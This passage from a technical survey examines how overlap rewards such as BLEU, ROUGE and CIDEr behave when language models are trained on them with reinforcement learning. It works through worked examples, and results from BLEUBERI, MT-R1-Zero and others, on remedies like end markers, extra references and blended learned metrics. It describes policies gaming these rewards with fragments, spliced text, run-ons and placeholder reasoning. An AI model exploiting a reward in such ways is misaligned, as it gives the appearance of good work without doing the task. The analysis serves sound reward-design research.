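where a larger $\alpha$ favors longer outputs. Before reinforcement learning, the best setting of $\alpha$ raised the system's BLEU on English-French development data from 30.3 to 31.2. After reinforcement learning on GLEU, the gain was only from 32.0 to 32.2. The likely reason is that GLEU had already lowered the reward for translations that left out part of the source.

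Length normalization during decoding removes a preference for short text that the search itself creates, without changing the reward or the policy. GRPO normally trains on random samples, which are drawn without comparing finished candidates, so a decoder's length penalty cannot cause or fix a problem that appears in those samples.

### Counting the end marker

A brevity penalty treats a fragment and a complete sentence of the same length alike. To distinguish them, the score needs information about where a sentence may end, which the reference texts contain. Scoring code usually strips the end-of-sentence marker before counting n-grams. Rennie and colleagues counted the marker as a word when they trained on CIDEr-D, and they reported that this "completely resolved" the problem of captions ending in "with a" or "and a".

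Adding the end marker affects the score through the n-grams that include it. A caption that stops at "with a" now contains the 2-gram "a" plus end marker, which no sensible reference caption contains. A caption that ends on the same noun as the reference gains a match. The scoring code should cut the output at its first end marker, and the update should apply to that marker too. Rennie and colleagues noted that rewarding any words after it would train the policy on text that the decoder never outputs.

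Phan, Henter and colleagues (2017), in *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning*, ran into the same failure with videos. Their dataset had 10,000 videos with 20 human captions each, and their models produced captions such as "a woman is talking to a" and "a girl is applying makeup to her". They suspected that 2-grams like "to a" were so common in the human captions that they earned reward almost anywhere. After they added the marker to the reference captions, the incomplete sentences largely disappeared. Both reports are only a few sentences long, and neither gives the number of fragments before and after, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But two teams with different data and models saw the same problem and the same cure. (Guo and colleagues, who had broken endings in 46% of captions, used a constraint on n-grams, a remedy that comes up under blocking.)

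### What the marker does to the horse caption

With the end-of-sentence marker in both texts, the fragment has a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.625, the caption ending in "beach" 0.82, and the one ending in "street" 0.59. A correct noun now produces two matches, one with the word before it and one with the marker after it. The break-even confidence falls from $F_1/2$ to $F_1/4$, so finishing the caption raises the expected score once the model is more than 16% confident in the noun, rather than 36%.

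The effect depends heavily on the metric. The table gives the confidence in "beach" above which finishing the caption raises the expected reward. Its last row uses invented word frequencies, explained below.

| Score | Marker not counted | Marker counted |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU without brevity penalty | 66% | 31% |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 44% | 44% |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 36% | 16% |
| BLEU | 4% | 2% |
| GLEU | any | any |
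| 2-grams with tf-idf weights | 36% | any |

The end marker does not discourage fragments under ROUGE-L or ROUGE-1. ROUGE-L matches words in the same order, with gaps allowed, and the marker is always last in both texts, so any output that ends on its own matches it, even a fragment. ROUGE-1 counts single words, so the marker matches there too. Under both scores, the marker only gives these outputs a small bonus over those that the length limit cuts off. A team that trains on ROUGE-L, as Paulus and colleagues did, needs a different remedy for broken endings.

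Even with ROUGE-2, the marker weakens the incentive to stop early but does not remove it. The policy still does better to stop before the noun if it is less than 16% sure of it. The complete caption "a man riding a horse" scores 0.43, still below the fragment, because the reference text ends in "beach" and the 2-gram "horse" plus end marker matches nothing either. The marker therefore fails the scoring test on the pair that exposed the problem. A second reference text ending in "horse" would let that 2-gram match.

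The end marker has a larger effect in CIDEr because tf-idf weights depend on how rare an n-gram is. Almost no human caption ends in "a", so the 2-gram made of "a" and the end marker gets close to the highest possible weight. The standard code treats an unseen n-gram as if it belonged to one image, which gives a weight of $\ln 113{,}287\approx 11.6$ for the 113,287 images Rennie and colleagues trained on. A 2-gram found in the captions of a third of all images has a weight of only 1.1. Since the fragment's ending matches nothing, it adds nothing to the numerator of the cosine similarity, but the square of its weight increases the norm in the denominator.

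Suppose that "a man" and "on a" each occur in the captions of one image in three, and that every other 2-gram in these captions occurs in those of one in fifty, except the fragment's ending, which never occurs. When only 2-grams are counted, adding the marker lowers the fragment's similarity to the reference caption from 0.62 to 0.33. The "street" caption falls from 0.56 to 0.48, and the "beach" caption rises from 0.74 to 0.78. Finishing the caption now earns a higher reward however unsure the model is of the noun, because even a caption with the wrong noun scores higher than the fragment. "A man riding a horse" also scores higher, at 0.38, although CIDEr-D's length penalty brings it and the fragment level at 0.31. As a single token, the marker occurs in every caption, so its weight is zero and matching it adds nothing to the score.

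The frequencies are invented, so only the direction of the effect is reliable, and it is consistent with what Rennie and colleagues saw. To get the effect in practice, the code must also count n-gram frequencies on captions that include the marker. Otherwise it will treat every ending as unseen, including normal ones.

### When the model has learned to stop early

Supervised training may also make a policy stop too soon, whatever the metric rewards. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) studied models that describe images in about ten words even when the task calls for detail. They attribute this to training on short captions, which made the end marker too probable. Their remedy, which uses no overlap score, has the model generate a caption and then lowers the probability of the end marker at the point where the caption stopped.

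A simpler alternative to this training is to forbid the end marker at decoding. In a comparison of the two methods on images whose human descriptions average 136 words, captions from one of the three models tested grew from 9.9 words to 36.6 with training and to 31.9 with the ban. GPT-4's coherence rating for these captions, out of 5, rose from 2.91 to 3.45 with training but fell to 1.37 with the ban. Under the ban, this model often strung several short captions together, and one of the other models filled the extra space with blank lines and a broken image link. The ban lengthened the text without changing what the model had learned to write after a complete caption.

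The training method also led the model to make up more objects. On a standard set of photographs, the share of objects it made up rose from 2.4% to 7.3%, while the share of human-named objects it mentioned rose from 43.8% to 60.8%. The training signal doesn't indicate when a caption is long enough, so Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva stopped training when captions reached 60 tokens. They found that training for longer increased invention and repetition.

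CIDEr could not have shown the models where to stop. On the 136-word descriptions, it gave nearly every version of the three models a score of 0.00, including versions whose captions were clearly better. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva attribute this to the growing number of n-grams that can fail to match. If they used the common captioning toolkit, which reports CIDEr-D as "CIDEr", the length penalty alone would explain the zeros, because it multiplies the score of a caption 100 words too short by about $e^{-139}$. With that large a length difference, a caption scores zero whether it ends correctly or in a fragment, with or without the marker.

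## Adding more and better reference texts

Even with the end marker counted, the complete caption "a man riding a horse" scores below the fragment, because the only reference text goes on to mention a beach. Another person describing the same picture might well have stopped at the horse. Most overlap scores accept several reference texts, so one remedy is to collect more. Another is to replace the existing ones with better ones. Both remedies change scores, but they don't always fix the scores that were wrong.

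### How scores combine several reference texts

BLEU pools the reference texts in the set $S$ by capping each n-gram at its highest count in any of them:

$$m_n=\sum_{g}\min\Big(C_y(g),\ \max_{s\in S}C_s(g)\Big)$$

ROUGE code usually scores the output against each reference text separately, then keeps the best score or takes the average. Suppose the horse picture gets a second reference text, "someone is riding a horse along the shore". The ROUGE-2 F1 scores are then:

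| Output | First text only | Best of two | Average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man riding a horse on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| a man riding a horse on a | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| a man riding a horse on a street | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| a man riding a horse | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| someone rides a horse along the shore | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

With the best-of rule, the paraphrase's score rises from 0.14 to 0.62 and passes the short caption's. The fragment stays at 0.71. Under this rule, an extra reference text can raise a score but never lower it, and the same is true of BLEU's pooled precisions. Averaging lowers the fragment's score, but it also lowers the scores of the good captions that resemble the first text, and the fragment stays in second place.

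An extra text can still help by raising a complete caption's score above the fragment's. If the second text is "a man is riding a horse", the short caption's score rises to 0.67, which is not quite enough. If the code also counts the end marker, the short caption gets 0.73 and the fragment 0.63. The two corrections pass the scoring test on this pair only when used together.

Under the best-of rule, more reference texts also make it safer to name the noun. With one text, stopping before the noun gives a higher expected reward unless the noun has at least a 36% chance of matching. Suppose 30% of people would write "beach" there, the rest would write "shore", "coast" or "sand", and the captions are otherwise identical. One text then contains "beach" 30% of the time, so stopping gives the higher expected reward. At least one of two texts contains it 51% of the time, so finishing the caption is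 better under the best-of rule. Stopping is still better under averaging, because each text matches only 30% of the time.

CIDEr also averages, which may be part of the reason why Phan and colleagues got fragments even with 20 reference captions per video.

### Splicing

BLEU's pooling has a side effect of its own. An output can collect matches from different reference texts, and the score has no check on whether the pieces fit together. Take "a man is riding a horse on a beach" and "a horse on a beach is carrying a man" as the two reference texts, and this output:

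> a man is riding a horse on a beach is carrying a man

The garbled sentence has a BLEU of 0.65 against either reference text alone, slightly below the 0.68 that "a man riding a horse on a beach" gets against the first text. Its BLEU rises to 0.92 against both texts together, because all its 3-grams and 4-grams occur in one text or the other, while the grammatical caption stays at 0.68. Computing BLEU against each text separately and keeping the highest score removes the garbled sentence's advantage.

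In long answers, a splice doesn't need a shared phrase at the join. Joining two borrowed sentences creates at most six n-grams that match no reference (one 2-gram, two 3-grams and three 4-grams), which hardly matters among hundreds. An answer could therefore make the same point twice, in the words of two different reference texts, and earn credit both times.

Extra reference texts can also reduce the brevity penalty. Adding the text about the shore, which is closer to the fragment in length, raises the fragment's BLEU from 0.53 to 0.61. Finishing the sentence with "beach" then raises the expected BLEU only if the model's confidence in that word is above 11%, up from 4%.

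### Agreement with human preferences

BLEUBERI, in which Chang and colleagues trained language models with BLEU as the reward, is the most thorough recent test of reference texts for an overlap reward. Before training, they measured how often BLEU gave the higher score to the answer a person preferred. They used about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and scored them against reference texts written by various language models. They excluded ties, so random guessing would agree with the users 50% of the time.

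| Rule for picking the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one text by a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one text by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five texts by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

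(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model.)

Who wrote the reference texts mattered far more than how many there were. Switching from a weak writer to a strong one added at least 11 points, while using five strong texts instead of one added about two. With references from a weak writer, BLEU did worse than a rule that picks the longer answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong model but produced poor reference texts, probably because it wrote too much. Its texts were 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored, compared with 1.6 times for Claude. Across the models that wrote references, the correlation between this length gap and agreement was −0.78. Chang and colleagues suspect that the unmatched n-grams in a very long text mask the difference between the two answers.

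One example shows how counting shared words can track quality. The prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer shared the language labels and the figure 6.1 with the reference text, and the worse one gave other numbers. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

BLEU and the reward model also seem to make different mistakes. Chang and colleagues put both scores on a common scale and averaged them. Even with a single reference text, the average matched users' judgments more often than either score alone, though training on the average brought no further gain.

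All these figures come from ordinary answers by chatbots that had not been trained to raise their BLEU scores, so they provide little evidence of how BLEU scores fragmentary or spliced text.

### Training with BLEU as the reward

The main BLEUBERI runs used only one reference text per prompt. Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, whose reference texts came partly from people (45%) and partly from language models. They kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's BLEU was lowest and trained for one pass with GRPO, sampling eight outputs per prompt. GPT-4.1-mini then graded the trained models on four instruction-following benchmarks. The averages were:

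| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO on the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO on BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models. With random rewards, the larger Qwen model reached only 35.3 and the smaller one fell to 25.8, so running GRPO does not fully explain the gain.

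BLEU did less well against supervised training than against the reward model. Given the same number of steps on the same texts, supervised training beat BLEU by 1.2 points on one Qwen model and 3.9 on the other, and tied on Llama. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. But supervised training is a baseline worth trying for anyone who already has good reference texts, since it gives the model no score to exploit.

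The larger Qwen model wrote shorter and less repetitive answers after BLEU training than after supervised training. It averaged 686 tokens per answer and repeated 15.5% of its phrases, compared with 947 tokens and 20.1%. Training with the reward model did better still, with 554 tokens and 13.2%. On Llama, however, the BLEU-trained model repeated slightly more than the supervised one, 18.9% against 17.4%.

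The BLEU-trained Qwen models also began many of their answers with "Certainly!" (27% for the larger model and 52% for the smaller). Fewer than 1% of the reference texts contain the word, so BLEU was not rewarding it. Models trained on the reward model did the same with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a slight tendency the models already had.

For the human evaluation, two co-authors who had not seen any outputs before compared 120 pairs of answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained on BLEU and the other on the reward model. The first annotator rated the BLEU version's answer at least as good in 67.5% of the pairs, and the second in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favor, so the second annotator preferred the reward model version's answer in the remaining 47.5%. The two annotators agreed only moderately. The result fits the claim that the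 models are about equally good, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference either way.

Chang and colleagues measured factuality with a program that splits an answer into claims, checks each by web search, and scores the answer on both the share and the number of supported claims.

| Questions | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
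| LongFact (long factual answers) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets. This makes some sense, because an answer can match the n-grams containing names and dates in a good reference text only by getting them right. The program doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question.

### Which reference texts worked best in training

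Chang and colleagues then varied the reference texts, training the larger Qwen model on the 1,000 hardest prompts.

| Reference texts | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| The original ones, one per prompt | 45.3 |
| Five per prompt: the original and four by language models | 44.2 |
| One by o4-mini | 42.9 |
| One by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| One by Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| One by DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
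| One by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Using five reference texts showed no gain over using the original one alone, and the 1.1-point gap between them is small enough to be noise. Five texts did beat any one text written by a language model, so pooling may be useful when it isn't clear which writer is best. The extra texts, four models' answers to all 50,000 prompts, cost only about $350.

The agreement figures were not much help in choosing a language model to write the references. Across the five models, the correlation between agreement with users and the trained model's benchmark average was 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but with five data points, a correlation that size could easily be chance.

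Training with Gemini's texts left the model almost where it started, and on two of the four benchmarks it scored below the starting model. The brevity penalty probably explains this. Gemini's texts averaged about 670 tokens, but training cut all outputs off at 512. A complete answer of 300 tokens would keep only 29% of its score after the penalty, while an output that reached the limit would keep 73%. BLEU would therefore reward the policy for writing until the cut-off, which is the familiar run-on failure. The benchmark averages can't confirm this, but the original reference texts fit the pattern, since Chang and colleagues had excluded any longer than 512 tokens. The five-text run also included Gemini's texts but did fine, because its penalty used the reference closest in length to the output, so one overlong text did no harm.

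Comparing the lengths of the reference texts with the output limit takes a minute and should come before any training run.

The choice of prompts mattered more than the number of reference texts. Training on 1,000 random prompts gave 40.7 instead of 45.3, and training on the 1,000 easiest gave 33.4, slightly below the starting model. On easy prompts, the sampled outputs probably all resemble the reference text and differ mainly in incidental wording, and GRPO's rescaling then magnifies those differences.

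### Why BLEUBERI did not collapse

None of these results resemble the broken captions and summaries of earlier work. Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, good reference texts and better training algorithms. Their data give some support for the role of the starting model. BLEU training added 10.3 points to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and only 3.7 to the 3-billion one, and Llama first needed a round of supervised training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ROUGE-L training likewise hurt the smaller model more. The results with Gemini's texts show that the reference texts had to be good, at least in length.

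Training was also short, at 1,250 steps for the main run, and the run on 1,000 prompts did just as well with a fifth of the data. Since a model can start exploiting a reward late in training, a good result after one pass doesn't show that a longer run would be safe.

Long answers probably also helped, because they reduce the reward for stopping early. A wrong final noun lowers the horse caption's ROUGE-2 score by 7%. In a 300-word answer with a reference text of the same length, it would lower the score by less than 0.2%.

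Another possible reason is a KL penalty. Chang and colleagues trained with TRL, an open-source library, and their paper doesn't state a KL coefficient. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the library's documentation from April 2025, the month before the paper appeared, lists a default of 0.04. If they kept the default, the penalty constrained the policy throughout training, and the good reference texts can't fully explain the result. Later versions of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* list a default of 0, so anyone who repeats the experiment today without setting the coefficient would train with no KL penalty.

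### Replacing literal reference texts

The quality of the reference texts also matters when the failure is overly literal wording. Human translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, a habit linguists call translationese. An overlap reward based on such translations reinforces the same habit in the policy.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to paraphrase German reference translations as much as possible without changing the meaning. Freitag and colleagues then used BLEU to rank the 22 systems in a 2019 English-German translation competition, and measured agreement with the human ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely.

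| Reference texts | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| The original translation | 0.72 |
| The original and a second human translation, pooled | 0.75 |
| Both translations and a paraphrase of each, pooled | 0.75 |
| A paraphrase of the original, alone | 0.79 |

One paraphrase alone did better than a pool of four texts that contained it, for the same reason that the fragment's score stayed at 0.71. Pooling can add matches but never remove them, so as long as a literal translation is in the pool, literal output still gets credit. In this case the paraphrases added hardly any new matches, because most of the n-grams they matched were already in the original translations.

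In BLEUBERI, by contrast, agreement rose with the number of reference texts. The two results are compatible because BLEUBERI judged single pairs of answers, where chance differences in wording can affect the scores, and extra texts can reduce that effect. Ranking whole systems already averages it out over some 2,000 sentences. Extra texts can't remove a bias that all the texts share, or even one that only some of them have.

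When the competition's winning system was scored against the original translations, the most common matching 4-gram was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. Against the paraphrases, the top matches were phrases with more content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake". Human raters found the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the originals, at 81.8 against 85.3 out of 100, so the translation that people rate highest isn't necessarily the best reference.

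In a follow-up, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) developed an English-German system twice, choosing its components once by BLEU on mostly standard reference translations and once by BLEU on the paraphrases. The version tuned on paraphrases scored lower on the standard translations, with 39.8 BLEU against 45.0, but linguists rated its quality higher, at 4.72 against 4.27 on a six-point scale. In direct comparisons, they found it more fluent 63.8% of the time and the other version more fluent 27.2% of the time.

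Combining four models when translating raised BLEU by up to 1.9 points against standard reference translations but lowered it slightly against paraphrased ones. Freitag and colleagues suspect that combining models favors common, average phrasing because it promotes the words all four agree on.

This is the clearest evidence that better reference texts change which output a score favors, but the optimization was much weaker than in reinforcement learning. The score only guided a few design decisions and the weights for choosing among 50 candidate translations. Training a policy directly on the score would leave far more room for exploits.

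Paraphrased reference texts would also give a noisier training signal. The best competition systems scored about 15 BLEU against them, compared with about 44 against the original translations. Many sentences would have no matching 4-gram, and the outputs in a GRPO group would more often have nearly equal scores.

Replacing the reference text doesn't stop fragments from outscoring complete captions either. If the shore caption is the only reference text, the old fragment falls to 0.31, below "a man riding a horse" at 0.36. But a new fragment, "someone rides a horse along the", scores 0.50, while the complete caption "someone rides a horse" scores 0.20.

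## Blending the overlap score with a learned metric

A new reference text only moves the problem, because every overlap score pays a fragment for the words it shares. A learned metric, meaning a neural network trained to score text quality, can give the fragment a low score whatever the reference text contains. Many teams therefore add one to the reward:

$$r(y)=w_o\,o(y)+w_m\,m(y)$$

Here $o$ is the overlap score, $m$ is the learned score, and the two $w$'s are their weights. Blending the scores corrects the reward if it changes which output scores highest, which depends on the weights and how widely each score varies.

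### What the weights mean

Suppose we score the horse captions by giving equal weight to ROUGE-2 F1 and a learned metric that runs from 0 to 1. The fragment has a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.71 and "a man riding a horse" has 0.50, so the learned metric must score the complete caption more than 0.21 above the fragment for it to rank higher. The paraphrase, at 0.14, needs a lead of more than 0.57 over the fragment. A learned metric that scores nearly all outputs between 0.5 and 0.9 would rarely produce that lead, because scores in that range differ by at most 0.4.

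In GRPO, only differences within a group of outputs count. With the sum as the reward, the advantage becomes

$$A(y_i)=\frac{w_o\,(o_i-\bar o)+w_m\,(m_i-\bar m)}{\sigma_r}.$$

A score's influence is its weight times its spread within the group. Adding 0.5 to every learned score changes nothing, but halving their spread has the same effect as halving their weight.

Two metrics with equal weights can therefore have very unequal influence on the reward. In *PEGRL*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained translation models on the plain sum of chrF++, an overlap score that mostly counts character n-grams, and COMETKiwi, a learned metric that needs only the source sentence and the translation. For a training sentence about a woman's fear of food waste, a model partway through training produced two Finnish translations, which roughly mean that she had "real worries about the decomposition of food"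 and "a genuine interest rate about the drowning of food". Their chrF++ scores differ by 0.005 and their COMETKiwi scores by 0.20, so the learned metric had forty times the influence on this pair. Shen, Zhou and colleagues picked the example by hand, so the average ratio is probably much smaller.

A simple fix is to sample outputs from the starting model, measure each score's typical standard deviation within a group, and divide the score by it before choosing weights. Equal weights then give the scores roughly equal influence, at least early in training. Standardizing each score inside every group is riskier because it magnifies meaningless differences, as GRPO's own rescaling does.

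That rescaling can even make training collapse. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained small translation models on the average of COMETKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how similar the source and the translation are in meaning. In a long run on Tibetan, the rewards within each group became almost identical, so the rescaling turned trivial differences into large updates. The model's chrF++ score fell from above 23 to below 2, out of 100. Stopping early avoided the collapse.

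### Adding, multiplying and gating

A sum is not the only way to combine two scores. They can also be multiplied, or the learned metric can act as a gate, so that an output earns no overlap credit unless its learned score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$r(y)=\begin{cases}m(y)+o(y) & \text{if } m(y)\ge\tau\\ m(y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The table compares the three on the horse captions, with invented learned scores and a threshold of 0.7.

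| Output | ROUGE-2 | Learned | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man riding a horse on a beach | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.72 | 1.70 |
| a man riding a horse on a | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.21 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| a man riding a horse on a street | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| a man riding a horse | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| someone rides a horse along the shore | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

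The sum and the product both rank "a man riding a horse" above the fragment, but they rank the paraphrase last. Only the gate ranks all three good captions above the two bad ones.

Multiplying the two scores makes their weights irrelevant, because doubling one score doubles every reward in the group and GRPO's rescaling cancels that out. The ranking depends instead on the ratios between outputs' scores. The fragment's ROUGE-2 is five times the paraphrase's, so the paraphrase earns the larger reward only if its learned-metric score is more than five times the fragment's. A product is useful against outputs that fail completely on one score, because a zero on either score makes the reward zero. With unsmoothed BLEU, however, every good paraphrase without a matching 4-gram also gets a reward of zero.

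The gate works here only because the invented score for the fragment is well below the threshold. If the learned metric gave the fragment 0.70, its reward would rise to 1.41, higher than the reward for the short complete caption.

A badly placed threshold can also create new errors. Shen and colleagues had their model translate a sentence and then edit its own draft. An edit that left the draft unchanged earned nothing if the estimated quality was below 0.95. For the sentence about food waste, one draft correctly mentioned a concern about "the loss of food" and scored 0.88 on COMETKiwi. If the threshold applies to COMETKiwi, as the paper's wording suggests, leaving this draft alone earns zero, while replacing its last word with a misspelled word for "use" earns 0.88 in total. The overlap score would not have prevented this, since chrF++ was about 0.40 for both versions. A second rule in the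 same reward gives −1 to any output that is excessively repetitive or exceeds the length limit. This rule is safer and directly relevant to run-ons.

### BLEU and COMETKiwi in MT-R1-Zero

The clearest test of a blended reward is in *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to translate between English and Chinese, using 13,130 sentence pairs from earlier translation competitions. They ran GRPO for one pass over the data, with eight outputs per prompt and no KL penalty.

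The model had to write its reasoning and then its translation, each between its own markers. An output in the wrong format got a reward of −3, and one in the right format got 1 plus a translation score. That score was BLEU on a scale of 0 to 1, COMETKiwi, or the unweighted sum of the two.

This gate on format dominates the training signal until the model has learned the format. If seven outputs in a group have rewards near 1.9 and one has −3, the standard deviation is about 1.6, and a difference of 0.1 in translation quality changes the advantage by only 0.06. The gate was also easy to exploit. When Feng and colleagues started from LLaMA and Tower models instead, the models often filled the reasoning section with placeholder text.

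The evaluation added XCOMET, a learned metric that was not part of any reward and that also compares the translation with a reference text. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, as BLEU / COMETKiwi / XCOMET:

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.2 / 68.3 / 85.0 | 31.1 / 63.4 / 69.8 |
| BLEU | 23.6 / 65.4 / 82.1 | 40.1 / 64.6 / 70.2 |
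| COMETKiwi | 16.6 / 71.7 / 86.1 | 23.1 / 72.1 / 79.4 |
| Sum of both | 24.0 / 70.8 / 86.2 | 41.0 / 69.4 / 76.4 |

In Chinese-to-English translation, training on BLEU alone raised BLEU but lowered both learned scores by about 2.9 points, while training on COMETKiwi alone raised COMETKiwi but lowered BLEU by 1.6 points. Training on the sum of the two raised all three scores. Feng and colleagues describe the translations from the BLEU-trained model as literal, those from the COMETKiwi-trained model as faithful in meaning but freer in wording, and those from the model trained on the sum as somewhere in between.

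Training on the sum of BLEU and COMETKiwi even produced higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone. This happened in both translation directions and at both model sizes, with the largest gap for the smaller model from English to Chinese (36.3 against 33.7). A likely reason is that when several outputs in a group have almost no matching 4-grams, COMETKiwi can still score the better ones higher.

From English to Chinese, training the larger model on BLEU did not lower its learned scores relative to the untuned base model. For the smaller model, COMETKiwi rose by 8.5 points and XCOMET fell by 1.5. So a BLEU reward doesn't always damage meaning, but an untuned base model is easy to beat. Supervised training of the 7-billion-parameter model on parallel data reached 67.3 on COMETKiwi and 74.3 on XCOMET, well above the BLEU-trained model. The model trained on the sum beat supervised training by about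 two points on each metric.

The BLEU reward also transferred worst to other languages. On three translation directions not seen in training, the average XCOMET score was 76.6 after BLEU training, 82.4 after COMETKiwi training and 82.0 after training on the sum of the two. Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 78.5.

### How independent is XCOMET?

XCOMET is in the same metric family as COMETKiwi, so a policy that exploits one may also score higher on the other. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference, in which a metric that has influenced a system becomes less trustworthy for scoring that system, as do related metrics.

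In one experiment that bears directly on this pair, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 English-Chinese examples, chosen at random or by metric from a pool of 10 million. Choosing by COMETKiwi raised the model's XCOMET score from 70.2 to 74.4, almost as high as choosing by a version of XCOMET (75.3). Some of that improvement was real, since BLEU also rose from 21.7 to 26.2. Choosing by XCOMET raised the COMETKiwi score much less, from 67.8 to 68.5, while choosing by MetricX, a metric from outside the family, raised it to 72.1.

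They also used COMET, a metric from the same family, to pick the best of 20 candidate translations. From English to Chinese, COMET, COMETKiwi and XCOMET scores all rose while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2, the same pattern as in the COMETKiwi-trained model. Compared with human ratings, COMET overrated the translations it was used to choose. Pombal and colleagues suspect that the distortion is weaker when a metric is used in training than when it is used to pick the final output, but they did not test reinforcement learning.

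For MT-R1-Zero, any bias in XCOMET should favor the model trained on COMETKiwi alone, since it was trained most directly to score well on that family of metrics. The tie from Chinese to English is therefore good evidence for the summed reward. From English to Chinese, the COMETKiwi-only model's three-point lead is harder to interpret. Its BLEU was eight points below the starting model's, which could mean that it worded translations more freely or that it exploited a flaw shared by XCOMET and COMETKiwi.

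XCOMET still seems to track translation quality after this kind of training. Shen and colleagues compared their models with versions trained with the MT-R1-Zero method, using two large language models to judge the translations. From English to Finnish, the new method scored 6.7 points higher on XCOMET, and GPT-5.2 rated its translations better for 627 of 998 sentences and the older method's better for 361. From Chinese to English, the XCOMET gap was half a point, and Gemini 3 Pro's judgments split 459 to 453.

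A safer evaluation uses several unrelated metrics and some human ratings. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) chose translations with one version of COMETKiwi, evaluated them with five other metrics, including BLEU and MetricX, and added human ratings for English-Japanese. Pombal and colleagues also offer a statistical correction, which replaces the metric's inflated score with a prediction based on the scores of other metrics. The predictor is trained on systems that the metric has not influenced.

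### Facts and questions in summaries

In summarization, the second score can check content directly. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, trained a model to summarize chest X-ray reports. Their reward was a weighted sum of ROUGE-L and a correctness score. A rule-based program recorded whether findings such as pneumonia were present according to each summary, and the correctness score was the share of findings on which the generated and reference summaries agreed.

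The paper's opening example shows why ROUGE alone is dangerous here. The reference text reports a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A summary that says "no pneumothorax" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.77, while a correct one with different wording gets 0.44. Adding the correctness score with equal weight would not reverse the ranking. The paper reports results for nine findings, so one wrong finding lowers the correctness score by only 0.11, and the false summary would still win by 1.66 to 1.44. To reverse the ranking, the correctness score would need about three times the weight of ROUGE-L.

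They tested each reward on reports from two hospitals. These results are for Stanford, which had the larger training set. F1 here measures how accurately the summaries report the findings.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 46.6 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 49.5 | 63.2 |
| Correctness | 48.0 | 65.9 |
| Both | 49.3 | 64.5 |

Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that ROUGE-L alone produced most of the factual improvement. Radiology summaries are short and formulaic, so matching the wording often means matching the findings. All the reinforcement learning runs also kept the maximum-likelihood loss, which may have prevented the broken text seen elsewhere.

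Two radiologists compared 50 summaries from the blended model with the supervised model's. Overall, they preferred the blended model's summary in 48% of comparisons and the supervised model's in 28%. On fluency, which neither reward measured directly, they preferred the blended model's in 7% and the supervised model's in 33%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried BERTScore, but it worked poorly on radiology reports. They attributed this to its training on web and news text. A learned metric needs to be tested on the task's data before it is used in a reward.

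Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, used question answering as the second score. Their program made questions from a news article by masking names in it, and a question-answering model tried to fill the gaps using only the summary. One score measured how well its answers matched the missing names, and another how much probability it gave to the correct ones. They added both to ROUGE-L, first with equal weights and then with weights fitted to human ratings of 50 summaries. Three people then rated new summaries from 1 to 10:

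| Reward | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 7.07 | 5.82 |
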